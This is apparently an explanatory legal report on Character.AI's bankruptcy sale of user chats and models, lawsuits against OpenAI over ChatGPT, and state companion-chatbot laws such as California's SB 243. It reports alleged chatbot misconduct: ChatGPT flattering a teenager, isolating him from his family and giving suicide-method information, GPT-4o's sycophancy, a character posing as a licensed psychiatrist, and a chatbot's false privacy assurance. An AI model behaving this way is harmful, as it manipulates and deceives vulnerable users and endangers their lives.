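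Kentucky blacked out parts of its public complaint because it had agreed to keep documents from Character.AI confidential. The redactions include what two users told the company in their 2025 complaints. The state takes no position on whether this material should stay secret while the case continues, and reserves the right to challenge the redactions.

In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued over a character that presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist, an allegation similar to one of Garcia's. Character.AI later listed both states among its 20 largest unsecured creditors.

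### Bankruptcy and the auction

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it sells assets or reorganises its debts. The company's investment banker, Adam Dunayer, told the court that another bank had approached about 28 possible buyers and investors, starting in August 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*). He said they admired the product and its users but considered "the litigation and regulatory overhang" too great. Only one made a proposal, and it did not lead to a deal.

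Dunayer was trying to persuade the judge that a short auction would be enough, so the company had a reason to stress how thoroughly it had already looked for a buyer. Legal risk made a rescue harder, but the lawsuits only partly explain the failure. Character.AI was spending more on computing than it earned, and would have needed new money or deep cuts even if nobody had sued.

Disney had already agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's technology and for some of the company's own legal claims. It paid $7.5 million of this before the bankruptcy and planned to hire most of the staff, but did not want to run the app. A year earlier, Disney had ordered Character.AI to remove Disney characters, saying the company's chatbots could be dangerous to children.

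On 14 November, Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, incorporated the day before, as the opening bidder for the app, at $10 million plus some liabilities. It tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge, Brendan Shannon, approved the bid on condition that Character.AI name the backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

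Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with a bid that the company values at more than $32 million. About $24.7 million of that is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs would get the brand, website, apps and AI models. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* names Immersive Holdings as the backup bidder.

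Both sales still needed court approval on 6 December, and Shannon had moved the hearing from 3–4 December to 7–8 December, according to Faisal (2026) in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*. If Shannon approves the sales, the company expects to complete both around the end of December.

### Who can still be made to pay

The two sales would bring in about $37 million in new cash, including $12.5 million that Disney has not yet paid. That is under 2% of the $2.7 billion in Google's 2024 licensing deal.

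Injured users are among the last to be paid from the $37 million. Under American bankruptcy law, lenders with collateral are paid first, then the costs of the bankruptcy, then debts such as recent wages and taxes. Injury claims normally come next, alongside unpaid suppliers' claims, unless insurance covers them. A settlement that the company had agreed to but not yet paid would usually rank there too. Suppose creditors with priority took $22 million of the $37 million, and ordinary claims came to $150 million. Each ordinary creditor would get ten cents on the dollar, so a family owed $5 million would receive $500,000.

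Kentucky and Pennsylvania may do no better than private plaintiffs at collecting money from the company. The bankruptcy pauses private suits against it, while states can usually continue suits to enforce the law. But states cannot collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy, and if the case became a Chapter 7 liquidation, fines that don't compensate anyone would rank behind injury claims.

The buyer wants to avoid liability for past claims. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says Character.AI is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of earlier claims, which is common in bankruptcy because buyers pay more for assets without old debts. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November requires a court order finding that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions"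 before the sale closes. The buyer would take on some of the company's other liabilities and would be responsible for harm it causes by running the app.

Harm that builds up over years would be harder to assign to one owner. A user might become dependent on a character in 2025 and suffer a crisis in 2027, after months of conversation under each owner. Sale orders also don't always fully protect the buyer. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that General Motors' bankruptcy sale did not block certain claims by car owners whom the old company had failed to notify of a known ignition defect. That court's rulings don't bind courts in Delaware, but a Character.AI user who received no proper notice might try a similar argument.

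Google and the founders are not bankrupt, so people who have not settled can still sue them. Under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, a bankruptcy plan cannot release them from liability unless the people with claims against them consent. Google is by far the richest possible defendant, but a new plaintiff would have to prove what Garcia had only alleged, that Google helped build the defective product or knew of the defect and assisted anyway. Kentucky's claims against the founders are based on their personal roles in designing and running Character.AI, so a court could hold them liable whatever happens to the company.

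### Users' conversations in the sale

State attorneys general have fought the sale mainly over chat histories. They say Character.AI's data covers more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belong to minors. The $24.7 million in cash, which also pays for the app and its models, comes to just over a dollar per account.

In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its data. Shannon indicated on 30 October that he would overrule objections to the auction's rules. The template contract the company then offered bidders contained none of the nine conditions (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). Forty-two attorneys general later objected to the sale itself.

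The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise the court. Bankruptcy law requires one when a company wants to sell personal data in breach of its own privacy policy, so the dispute depended on what users had agreed to. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company says its policy already permits the transfer. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the US Trustee called the policy "ambiguous" and quoted a chatbot that assured users nothing would be shared without their explicit permission. That reply was not part of the policy, but a user who had confided in the chatbot for months might well have believed it.

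The US Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson as ombudsman on 18 November. The ombudsman's role is to review any proposed sale involving accounts, chats, sensitive information or AI assets and advise the court on privacy, according to North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). Only the judge can impose the conditions an ombudsman recommends.

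Character.AI replied on 2 December that the transfer is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said Smirks and Pangs will run the platform and needs the histories so that existing users can keep their accounts and characters. The company also said that no accounts belonging to users under 18, or data associated with them, will transfer, and that the buyer is committed to maintaining its safety and privacy standards.

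The signed contract gives users less than that statement suggests. Character.AI's promises about consent, age checks and minors expire when the sale closes, and the buyer commits to no privacy or safety rules after that. The contract also requires an order that lets chats transfer without further consent and imposes no duties the buyer has not accepted. Excluding minors' accounts will work only as well as the company's age checks, so the account of a 15-year-old who signed up as an adult would transfer with the adults' accounts.

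The company has a point about continuity, because an adult who has talked to one character for three years could lose it if the chat histories were not transferred. But instead of moving every conversation or deleting them all, the judge could have the buyer ask each adult for consent at the next login and erase the histories of people who refused or did not return within a set time. Attached users would keep their companions, and people who had left the platform would not have their private conversations passed to a new owner. This would conflict with the contract's terms on consent, so Smirks and Pangs would have to agree to change them, and could walk away instead.

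### Destroying models trained on the data

Withholding a child's account from the sale does not undo the company's earlier use of it. Character.AI discloses that it trains its models on users' interactions. A model can retain personal information from its training data, and people can sometimes extract it. Even if nobody could extract it, the buyer would still get a product that children's conversations helped improve. Jones points out that nobody has publicly established whether Sewell's chats were used to train the models now for sale.

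On 20 November the states asked Shannon to exclude certain sensitive data, and the models trained on it, from the sale. They cited cases in which the FTC had required companies to destroy such models. In 2022 the FTC required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo to delete data collected from children under 13 through a weight-loss program, and any models or algorithms built with it. Everalbum, which ran a photo app, had to destroy models and algorithms built with its users' biometric information.

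Destroying the models is an attractive remedy because a fine alone can leave a company with a profitable model built on data it should never have had. But both companies agreed to those orders to settle FTC cases, so the orders do not show that a bankruptcy judge would impose the same remedy on an unwilling company. No court has yet found that Character.AI collected or used children's data unlawfully. Kentucky alleges this but does not list destroying the models among the remedies it seeks.

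Destroying a model could also hurt creditors and users. The company cannot simply cut one child's conversations out of a finished model, so it would have to discard the model or retrain it from a version that predates the data. If the buyer then withdrew or paid less, injured families and other creditors would have less money to recover. Adult users might find their companions altered or gone. A court could limit this damage by ordering the destruction only of models trained on unlawfully obtained data and giving the buyer time to replace them.

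That would require knowing which models those are. According to the states' filings, as Jones describes them, the company has assured its bidder that it has records tracing each model's training data to its source and to any consent that covered it. Jones wants Shannon to pause the sale of the data and models until someone has examined those records thoroughly. The contract's deadline for closing is 31 December.

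## The lawsuits against OpenAI

Unlike Character.AI, OpenAI can afford to pay for harm, but no court has yet decided whether it must. OpenAI has faced dozens of private suits over ChatGPT since August 2025, and in 2026 nine American states and British Columbia also sued. In the private suits, families argue that ChatGPT's design contributed to particular deaths and breakdowns. The states mainly argue that OpenAI misled the public about safety, a claim that may be easier to prove.

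### From homework helper to confidant

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, says he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and within months was confiding in it about his anxiety. By March he was spending nearly four hours a day on it and had called it his "primary lifeline". When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". The Raines allege that it later gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from letting his family find out.

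They blame the design of GPT-4o, the model he used. Its memory, on by default, stored details of his life and beliefs. It imitated human empathy, flattered him, invited him to keep talking and was available at any hour. A company can build all these features into a general assistant without meaning to sell companionship, and most of them are useful to someone who only wants help with chemistry.

The Raines also argue that the safeguards weakened just when Adam needed them. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. GPT-4o had scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in safety tests that used a single message. When OpenAI later tested it in conversations with several exchanges, the score fell to 73.5%. Attached users have long conversations, so the single-message tests gave little information about these users' safety.

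The Raines also argue, less convincingly, that ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide until May 2024, when OpenAI told it to help users "feel heard" and not to "change or quit the conversation". The earlier guideline, as their complaint quotes it, covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which does not clearly include a user confiding suicidal feelings. OpenAI's February 2025 guidelines still barred ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm, so the Raines have better evidence that ChatGPT broke OpenAI's rules than that the rules allowed what it did.

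Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four over deaths and three by people who survived a crisis. The plaintiffs describe much the same features. According to Fortune (2025), they say ChatGPT drove people to suicide or delusions even when those people had no earlier mental health problems.

### What the families must prove

Most of the private suits rest on claims of defective design, failure to warn and negligence. Each claim requires proof that OpenAI's conduct or product was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a trivial factor but not necessarily the only cause.

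| Claim | What the family must also prove | A likely dispute in the Raine case |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | ChatGPT is a product, and it was less safe than an ordinary user would expect or its design created more risk than benefit | Whether ending conversations about suicide would have been safer |
| Failure to warn | OpenAI knew, or could have known, of a danger that ordinary users would not recognise, and did not warn them adequately | Whether Adam's parents would have seen a warning and acted on it |
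| Negligence | OpenAI took less care than a reasonable company would have | Whether about a week of safety testing, as the Raines allege, was enough for GPT-4o |

The first two are strict liability claims, so plaintiffs don't have to prove that the company was careless. Under California's risk-benefit test, once plaintiffs show that the design caused the harm, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

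The suits also bring claims under California's Unfair Competition Law. Zane Shamblin's parents, who sued in November 2025, argue that ChatGPT in effect practised psychotherapy without a licence. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) calls this claim unconventional. A court would not have to decide what makes a design defective, but it would have to decide when sympathetic conversation becomes therapy.

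The Raines argue that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT stop when a user talked about suicide, just as it refuses to reproduce a whole copyrighted book. Their own figures show why this is harder. According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but rated only 181 as more likely than not to contain it and only 23 above 90%. It gave the last image he uploaded a score of zero. A high threshold would have missed most of the warning signs, while a low one would also have cut off many people who were in no danger. A person in crisis who depends on a chatbot may also be worse off if it suddenly stops replying. The Raines say OpenAI should also have alerted a parent or brought in a trained human, which would avoid that problem.

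### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI answered the Raines' lawsuit in November 2025, saying Adam's full chat history showed that ChatGPT did not cause his death, Insurance Journal (2025) reports. Adam had told the chatbot that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that people he asked for help had ignored him. OpenAI also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times.

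The Raines' complaint also quotes Adam as saying he had felt suicidal since he was about 11, so both sides appear to accept that the problem began before ChatGPT. A defendant can still be liable for making an existing illness worse, and the law generally does not excuse a defendant because the victim was unusually vulnerable. If Adam's messages revealed his history, they made the danger easier for OpenAI to foresee.

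The 100 referrals are also compatible with the Raines' account. They amount to about one for every four of the 377 flagged messages. A chatbot can give someone a helpline number and then continue a harmful conversation, so the number of referrals matters less than what else the replies contained.

Causation is still the hardest part of the families' case. Altman estimated in September 2025 that about 1,500 people a week probably discussed suicide with ChatGPT and then killed themselves. With so many users, some deaths would follow such conversations even if ChatGPT had no effect, and some people may be alive because they used it. A jury would have to read the messages alongside medical records and testimony from people who knew Adam, and judge whether a safer design would have changed what happened.

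OpenAI's least persuasive defence is that Adam misused the product. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes OpenAI's argument that his "unforeseeable use" and "improper use" contributed to the harm. In its terms, OpenAI barred users from seeking advice on self-harm and told them not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of information. But misuse is generally a weak excuse if the maker could have foreseen it, and OpenAI had written guidelines for replying to suicidal users. Adam was also a minor, and California generally lets minors cancel their contracts. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT as it was programmed to be used.

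OpenAI also points to the safeguards it has added, including parental controls introduced in September 2025. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests that simulate long conversations about mental health and a feature that would alert a contact chosen by an adult user. These changes cannot show that ChatGPT was safe when Adam used it. California courts generally do not accept later improvements as proof of negligence, but they do allow such evidence in strict liability cases, where the Raines could use it to argue that a safer design was already possible.

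### Where the private cases stand

In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined 12 suits from across California into one coordinated proceeding and recommended that it be held in San Francisco. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) also paused the suits until a new judge took over, and in the meantime barred disputes over evidence and challenges to the complaints. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank, the plaintiff in a case over a killing, opposed it. Coordination spares each family from separately proving what OpenAI knew, but it also put the oldest case on hold.

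Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits in San Francisco on 14 October. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). A separate proposed class action, filed a day earlier on behalf of a mother and her two children, concerns OpenAI's collection of children's data.

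No judge in the coordinated cases appears to have set a trial date or ruled on whether the families' claims are legally sound. In November 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* said the families were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and the deaths led to separate suits against OpenAI. First County Bank is suing in state court over whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and Soelberg's estate is suing in federal court over whether it contributed to his. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to put the federal case on hold, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything, according to the Daily Journal (2026). The two courts may therefore reach different conclusions about how ChatGPT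 affected Soelberg.

### Florida's complaint and the consumer protection theory

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. At the start of its complaint, the state cites OpenAI's web page about parental controls and responds, "Not so." The complaint names Altman and five OpenAI entities as defendants.

In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing safety warnings from its own staff. Florida's consumer protection law prohibits business practices that are likely to mislead a reasonable customer. If a company told parents that its controls would protect a teenager in crisis, while its tests showed that they often failed, the claim would be misleading whether or not the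 child was later harmed.

As in Kentucky's suit against Character.AI, Florida does not have to prove under this law that the chatbot caused a death. A death can still be evidence that the product was dangerous or that OpenAI had learned of the danger. The penalty depends most on what the company knew. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive. Internal test results and staff warnings are therefore important evidence.

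Florida's ten counts also include negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). The negligence and strict liability counts do require proof that ChatGPT injured someone. Florida is seeking penalties, damages, a court order changing OpenAI's conduct and the surrender of profits.

OpenAI can reasonably answer part of the consumer protection claim. Courts often treat a vague statement that a product is "safe" as sales talk, and OpenAI has publicly admitted since August 2025 that its safeguards can fail in long conversations. Florida could respond that few parents read such admissions. Punishing a company only for the gap between its claims and its knowledge also has a drawback, because the company can reduce its legal risk by making fewer claims or running fewer tests, neither of which makes the chatbot safer.

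### The eight states and British Columbia

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix found that the complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. Like Florida, the states argue mainly that OpenAI's safety claims are at odds with the harm its products caused. Their examples of misleading reassurance are ChatGPT's age ratings, OpenAI's origins as a non-profit and its unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research. The age ratings are probably the best example, since parents might rely on them when deciding whether to let a child use the app.

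The states also treat sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. That intent is harder to prove. OpenAI has admitted that GPT-4o was sycophantic, but the states would need internal records to show that the company wanted users to become dependent rather than merely failed to prevent it.

The plaintiffs are asking for civil penalties, damages and orders to change how ChatGPT works, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*. They also want OpenAI to delete data and to stop developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. The last demand has little to do with emotional attachment. But an order to make ChatGPT less agreeable could upset adults who are attached to it, as previous changes upset GPT-4o's users, so a court would need to consider how OpenAI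 should introduce the change.

Iowa proposed to pay its outside lawyers a contingent fee, which normally means a share of any money recovered. Blankinship, the state's chief deputy attorney general, called the arrangement cost-effective. It lets a small state sue a rich company, but it also gives the lawyers a reason to prefer a large payment over changes in the product.

In reply, OpenAI cited its protections for teenagers and said any rules should cover the whole industry. It also said teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). An average is a poor guide to the users at most risk. If one teenager in 100 used ChatGPT for four hours a day and the other 99 for 12 minutes, the average would still be just over 14 minutes.

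In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter limits on subjects such as suicide and sex. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that all the incidents in the states' complaints may date from before the launch. That would weaken the case for new restrictions but not the case for penalties over past claims. The article also reports that Common Sense Media found some of the new protections did not work as intended.

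British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 over a school shooting in the town of Tumbler Ridge. Because a ChatGPT user harmed the victims, the suit also raises the question of what OpenAI owes to people other than the user. OpenAI has already contested a similar suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack. These cases test how far a company must act on what users confide, but they depend less on attachment than the Raines' case does.

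### What the cases against Meta suggest

Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) identifies New Mexico's case against Meta as the template for the eight states' lawsuits. A jury there ordered Meta to pay $375 million for telling the public its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they weren't. A judge later added $567 million in other relief. New Mexico's law allows at most $5,000 per violation, so the jury's penalty implies at least 75,000 violations. The same number of violations in Florida could cost OpenAI up to $750 million.

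In August 2026 Meta agreed to a settlement worth up to $18 billion with nearly every state and stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. For a company as large as OpenAI, required changes to its product might matter more than the money.

The comparison has limits. Social media platforms mostly show people what other users have posted, and federal law generally protects them from liability for those posts, so the plaintiffs suing them focused on features such as the design of the feed. Because ChatGPT produces its own replies, OpenAI would find it harder to claim that protection. Platformer expects OpenAI to rely on the First Amendment instead, an argument that the judge in Garcia's case declined to accept at an early stage.

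A chatbot's influence is also easier to trace than a social media feed's, because a chat log records everything the chatbot told one person, in order. But no two users have the same conversation, so one shocking log does not show what ChatGPT usually tells people. A state needs OpenAI's own data to prove a wider pattern.

### What litigation can bring to light

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that it would not choose to publish. The Raines allege, for example, that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in conversations about mental health crises after May 2024. They make this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they think it is true but cannot yet prove it. OpenAI's files would confirm or refute the claim, and could also show who approved GPT-4o's release, what they knew and whether they put daily use ahead of safety.

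So far the suits have revealed more about users than about OpenAI. The Raines' complaint made public months of conversation with ChatGPT, a level of detail missing from OpenAI's averages and test scores. But the low score in longer tests came from OpenAI's system card rather than from the suits, and journalists uncovered the staff's doubts about the April 2025 update. Forty-two states are also investigating OpenAI, according to Platformer. They can demand documents, though the public may not see them unless a state goes to court.

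Even documents filed in court can stay hidden. OpenAI submitted Adam's transcripts under seal, citing their sensitivity, and the family later chose to keep only part of them secret, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). Refusenik's *Federal Judge Forces OpenAI to Reveal Massacre Chatbot Records* (2026), a strongly critical account, reports that a federal judge in the Tumbler Ridge litigation refused on 3 December 2026 to let OpenAI keep the gunman's chats entirely sealed. Privacy is a better reason for sealing records when a family requests the seal than when the defendant does.

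The courts are also slow. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, ten months after Adam's death, and a jury may not judge the model's design for years. OpenAI could settle before then, as Character.AI did, and keep its records and the settlement terms private.

Lawyers choose cases with severe harm and a clear record because they can win those. None of the suits described here was brought by someone who slowly lost touch with friends, or who grieved when OpenAI withdrew a model. There may be far more such people, but their losses are harder to prove and rarely worth the cost of a lawsuit.

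## California's SB 243 and the American state disclosure laws

A statute can set duties that apply before anyone is hurt, and can protect people whose losses would never justify a lawsuit. California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, was one of the first to do this for AI companions. It took effect in January 2026, too late to apply to the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. An earlier version of state senator Steve Padilla's bill restricted engagement tactics and required independent audits. The enacted version relies mainly on notices and self-reporting by operators.

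### Who has to comply

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like replies that adapt to the user, can meet the user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It defines the operator as whoever makes the platform available to a user in California, so a company that builds its app on another firm's model has to comply itself.

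The law exempts bots that companies use only for customer service, technical help and similar business tasks. It also exempts video-game characters that discuss only the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex. Stand-alone voice assistants are exempt if they neither sustain a relationship nor give replies likely to provoke emotion. ChatGPT fits none of these exemptions, because people don't use it only for work, so the law probably covers it, though no court appears to have ruled on this.

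A coalition led by TechNet, a technology trade group, called this definition too broad. The coalition asked whether a chatbot that conducts a mock job interview is meeting a social need, and whether remembering earlier questions amounts to a relationship. In *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that social needs are needs for friendship, romance and family, which a mock interview does not normally meet. The committee called it "essential" to include general assistants, since people have formed intense attachments to them.

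The reaction to GPT-4o's removal supports the committee's position. But the legal test is what a chatbot is capable of, and nearly any current assistant could act as a friend if a user asked. Operators cannot easily tell in advance which products a court would exclude.

### What operators must do

The duties depend on who the user is. An operator must tell adults that a companion is software only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human. Someone who downloads Replika to create an AI partner already knows it is software, so the law may not require the notice.

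If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must tell them that the chatbot is AI. During continuing use, it must remind the minor at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. That wording seems largely not to cover written sexual role-play of the kind Megan Garcia described.

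These duties apply only when the operator "knows" the user's age, which gives a company a reason not to find out. Luka and Character.AI both had age checks that children could easily get around. The only notice required for every user is a warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

An operator may not offer a companion chatbot unless it maintains a crisis protocol, and it must publish the details on its website. The protocol must aim to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The law does not require the operator to use a human reviewer, alert a parent or end the conversation.

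After the signing, Senator Steve Padilla's office published a statement in which Garcia said a companion chatbot would no longer be able to speak to a child about suicide. The law is weaker than that. It requires the operator to maintain a protocol but does not make it liable for every reply that gets through. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times, so it might well have met the referral duty had the law been in force.

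Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, lawyers' fees and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. For example, a user the operator knows is 15 might chat for six hours without a break on each of 30 days and see no reminders. That is two missed reminders a day, so the minimum damages would be $60,000 if a court counted each one separately. The teenager would still have to show that the missing reminders caused an injury, which may be hard. The law leaves older claims intact, so a family can also sue over a defective design, and an operator cannot avoid liability just by showing that it complied with SB 243.

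None of these duties concerns users who lose a companion. An operator can still alter or retire one overnight without giving notice.

### What legislators removed

When Common Sense Media (2025) endorsed the bill that February, it expected the bill to limit engagement tactics that harm minors and require reports of actual harm. The July version went further on some points, but most of its stricter provisions were later dropped.

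| | July 2025 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Regular, with a public summary | None |
| Engagement | Reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and against encouraging more use | No limit |
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | For everyone, at the start and every three hours | If a reasonable person would be misled; every three hours for known minors |
| Figures in the annual report | Times the operator detected suicidal thoughts; times the chatbot raised suicide | Crisis referrals issued |
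| Exemptions | Customer service | Also other business tools, some game characters and some voice assistants |
| Sexual content | No rule | Reasonable measures for known minors |
| Private right of action | At least $1,000 per violation | The same |

TechNet's coalition objected that audits and annual reports would cost the makers of general-purpose assistants a lot without making users much safer. The committee answered that large companies already detect talk of self-harm and presumably count it, so reporting would add little work. The committee wanted outside audits to keep companies from "grading their own homework".

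The coalition also opposed the private right of action and wanted the attorney general to be the only enforcer. It argued that a software glitch could expose a company to liability for a late reminder, and that private suits encourage secret settlements. Legislators kept the private right of action, which suggests they did not simply give the industry what it wanted.

The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) quotes an objection to the limit on engagement from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The group argued that the limit restricted speech and that the state had not shown chatbot addiction to be serious enough to justify it, especially for adults. The wording was too loose, because a ban on encouraging "increased engagement" might cover a better memory or a funnier character, both of which bring people back. A narrower ban on obstructing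 users who say goodbye would have matched the experimental evidence better and restricted less speech.

By September, the bill no longer included the engagement limit. According to the California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), the 4 September amendments then replaced the audits with self-reporting, cut back the notices and added exemptions. Neither September analysis explains which objections persuaded legislators.

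The bill lost some of its original supporters after the changes. Haworth (2025), in *SB 243 Remove Support*, withdrew the advocacy group Tech Oversight California's support, calling the result "little more than value signaling" and warning that other states might copy it. California's pediatricians also withdrew, according to KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025). The state's psychiatrists continued to support the bill, partly because they expected data on suicidal thoughts among minors, but the report required by the enacted law does not separate minors from adults.

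### How the annual report can mislead

From 1 July 2027, each operator must send an annual report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which must post the data online. The only figure in the report is the number of crisis referrals the operator issued in the previous calendar year, and the rest describes the operator's protocols. Operators with very different safety records could report the same number of referrals.

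| | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users at risk during the year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| At-risk users the software detects | 900 | 900 | 100 |
| Referrals sent to each detected user | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| At-risk users the software misses | 100 | 9,100 | 900 |
| **Referrals reported to the state** | **900** | **900** | **900** |

Operator A finds 90% of the people at risk, B finds 9% and C finds 10%, but each would publicly report 900 referrals. If C improved its software to find 900 people and still sent each one nine referrals, its total would rise to 8,100 and it would appear more dangerous than before. An operator whose software failed all year would report zero.

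The count also doesn't measure what users did after a referral. Of A's 900 users, 300 may have contacted a helpline, or only three. Some users may have been referred only because they quoted song lyrics.

The descriptions of protocols help a little, since an expert might notice that an operator searches only for a few obvious phrases. Operators must also use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but the law limits the report to a list of items that doesn't include the results. A company can publish more elsewhere, as OpenAI did with its estimates in October 2025, though it can choose what to include.

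The July version would have fixed only part of this. It would have counted how often the chatbot itself raised suicide, which could have exposed a dangerous product. But its count of detected cases would still have left out everyone the software failed to detect. An auditor could have estimated how many people were missed by reading a random sample of conversations the software had not flagged.

### Twelve state laws compared

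By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that the laws in California, Hawaii and New York were already in force. The other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027.

Injured users can sue in California, Oregon and Washington, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank cited by KQ2, found that state attorneys general enforce most of the laws.

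| | Usual rule | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Human-like chatbots that sustain a relationship | Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover chatbots that simulate human conversation; Hawaii has no exception for business bots |
| Disclosure | Tell users that the chatbot is AI | California requires this only for known minors and where users would be misled; Washington bars chatbots from claiming to be human |
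| Crisis protocol | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help | Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further steps in repeated or severe cases; Oregon requires clinical best practice |
| Engagement limits | Reasonable measures against manipulating minors | None in California, New York or Rhode Island; Connecticut bars offering minors a chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harms |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Injured users can also sue in California, Oregon and Washington |

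New York's entry describes its original law, and the state adopted much stricter limits for minors in October 2026.

Haworth was partly right about California's influence. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that bills in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington largely followed SB 243. But some of these states restored what California had dropped. IAPP's *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate* reports that, for minors, Washington restricts chatbots that mimic a romantic partner or ask for purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". That rule directly addresses the link between attachment and revenue. Adults generally get only the AI notice and the crisis protocol, even though many of the people who grieved for Replika and GPT-4o were adults.

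A law with a broad definition can still have narrow coverage. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) ranks Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska as having the widest scope. But NPR found that some of the laws enacted in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots, after heavy input from the technology industry.

Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* had described the pattern in March, while six state bills were pending. Five of them exempted chatbots inside another service, which could have let Google and Meta avoid the rules. Google publicly supported three of the six, and one of its representatives proposed changes to Hawaii's bill at a hearing. A spokesman for Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". Companies often help draft laws that affect them, and the similar wording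 alone does not prove that Google wrote it.

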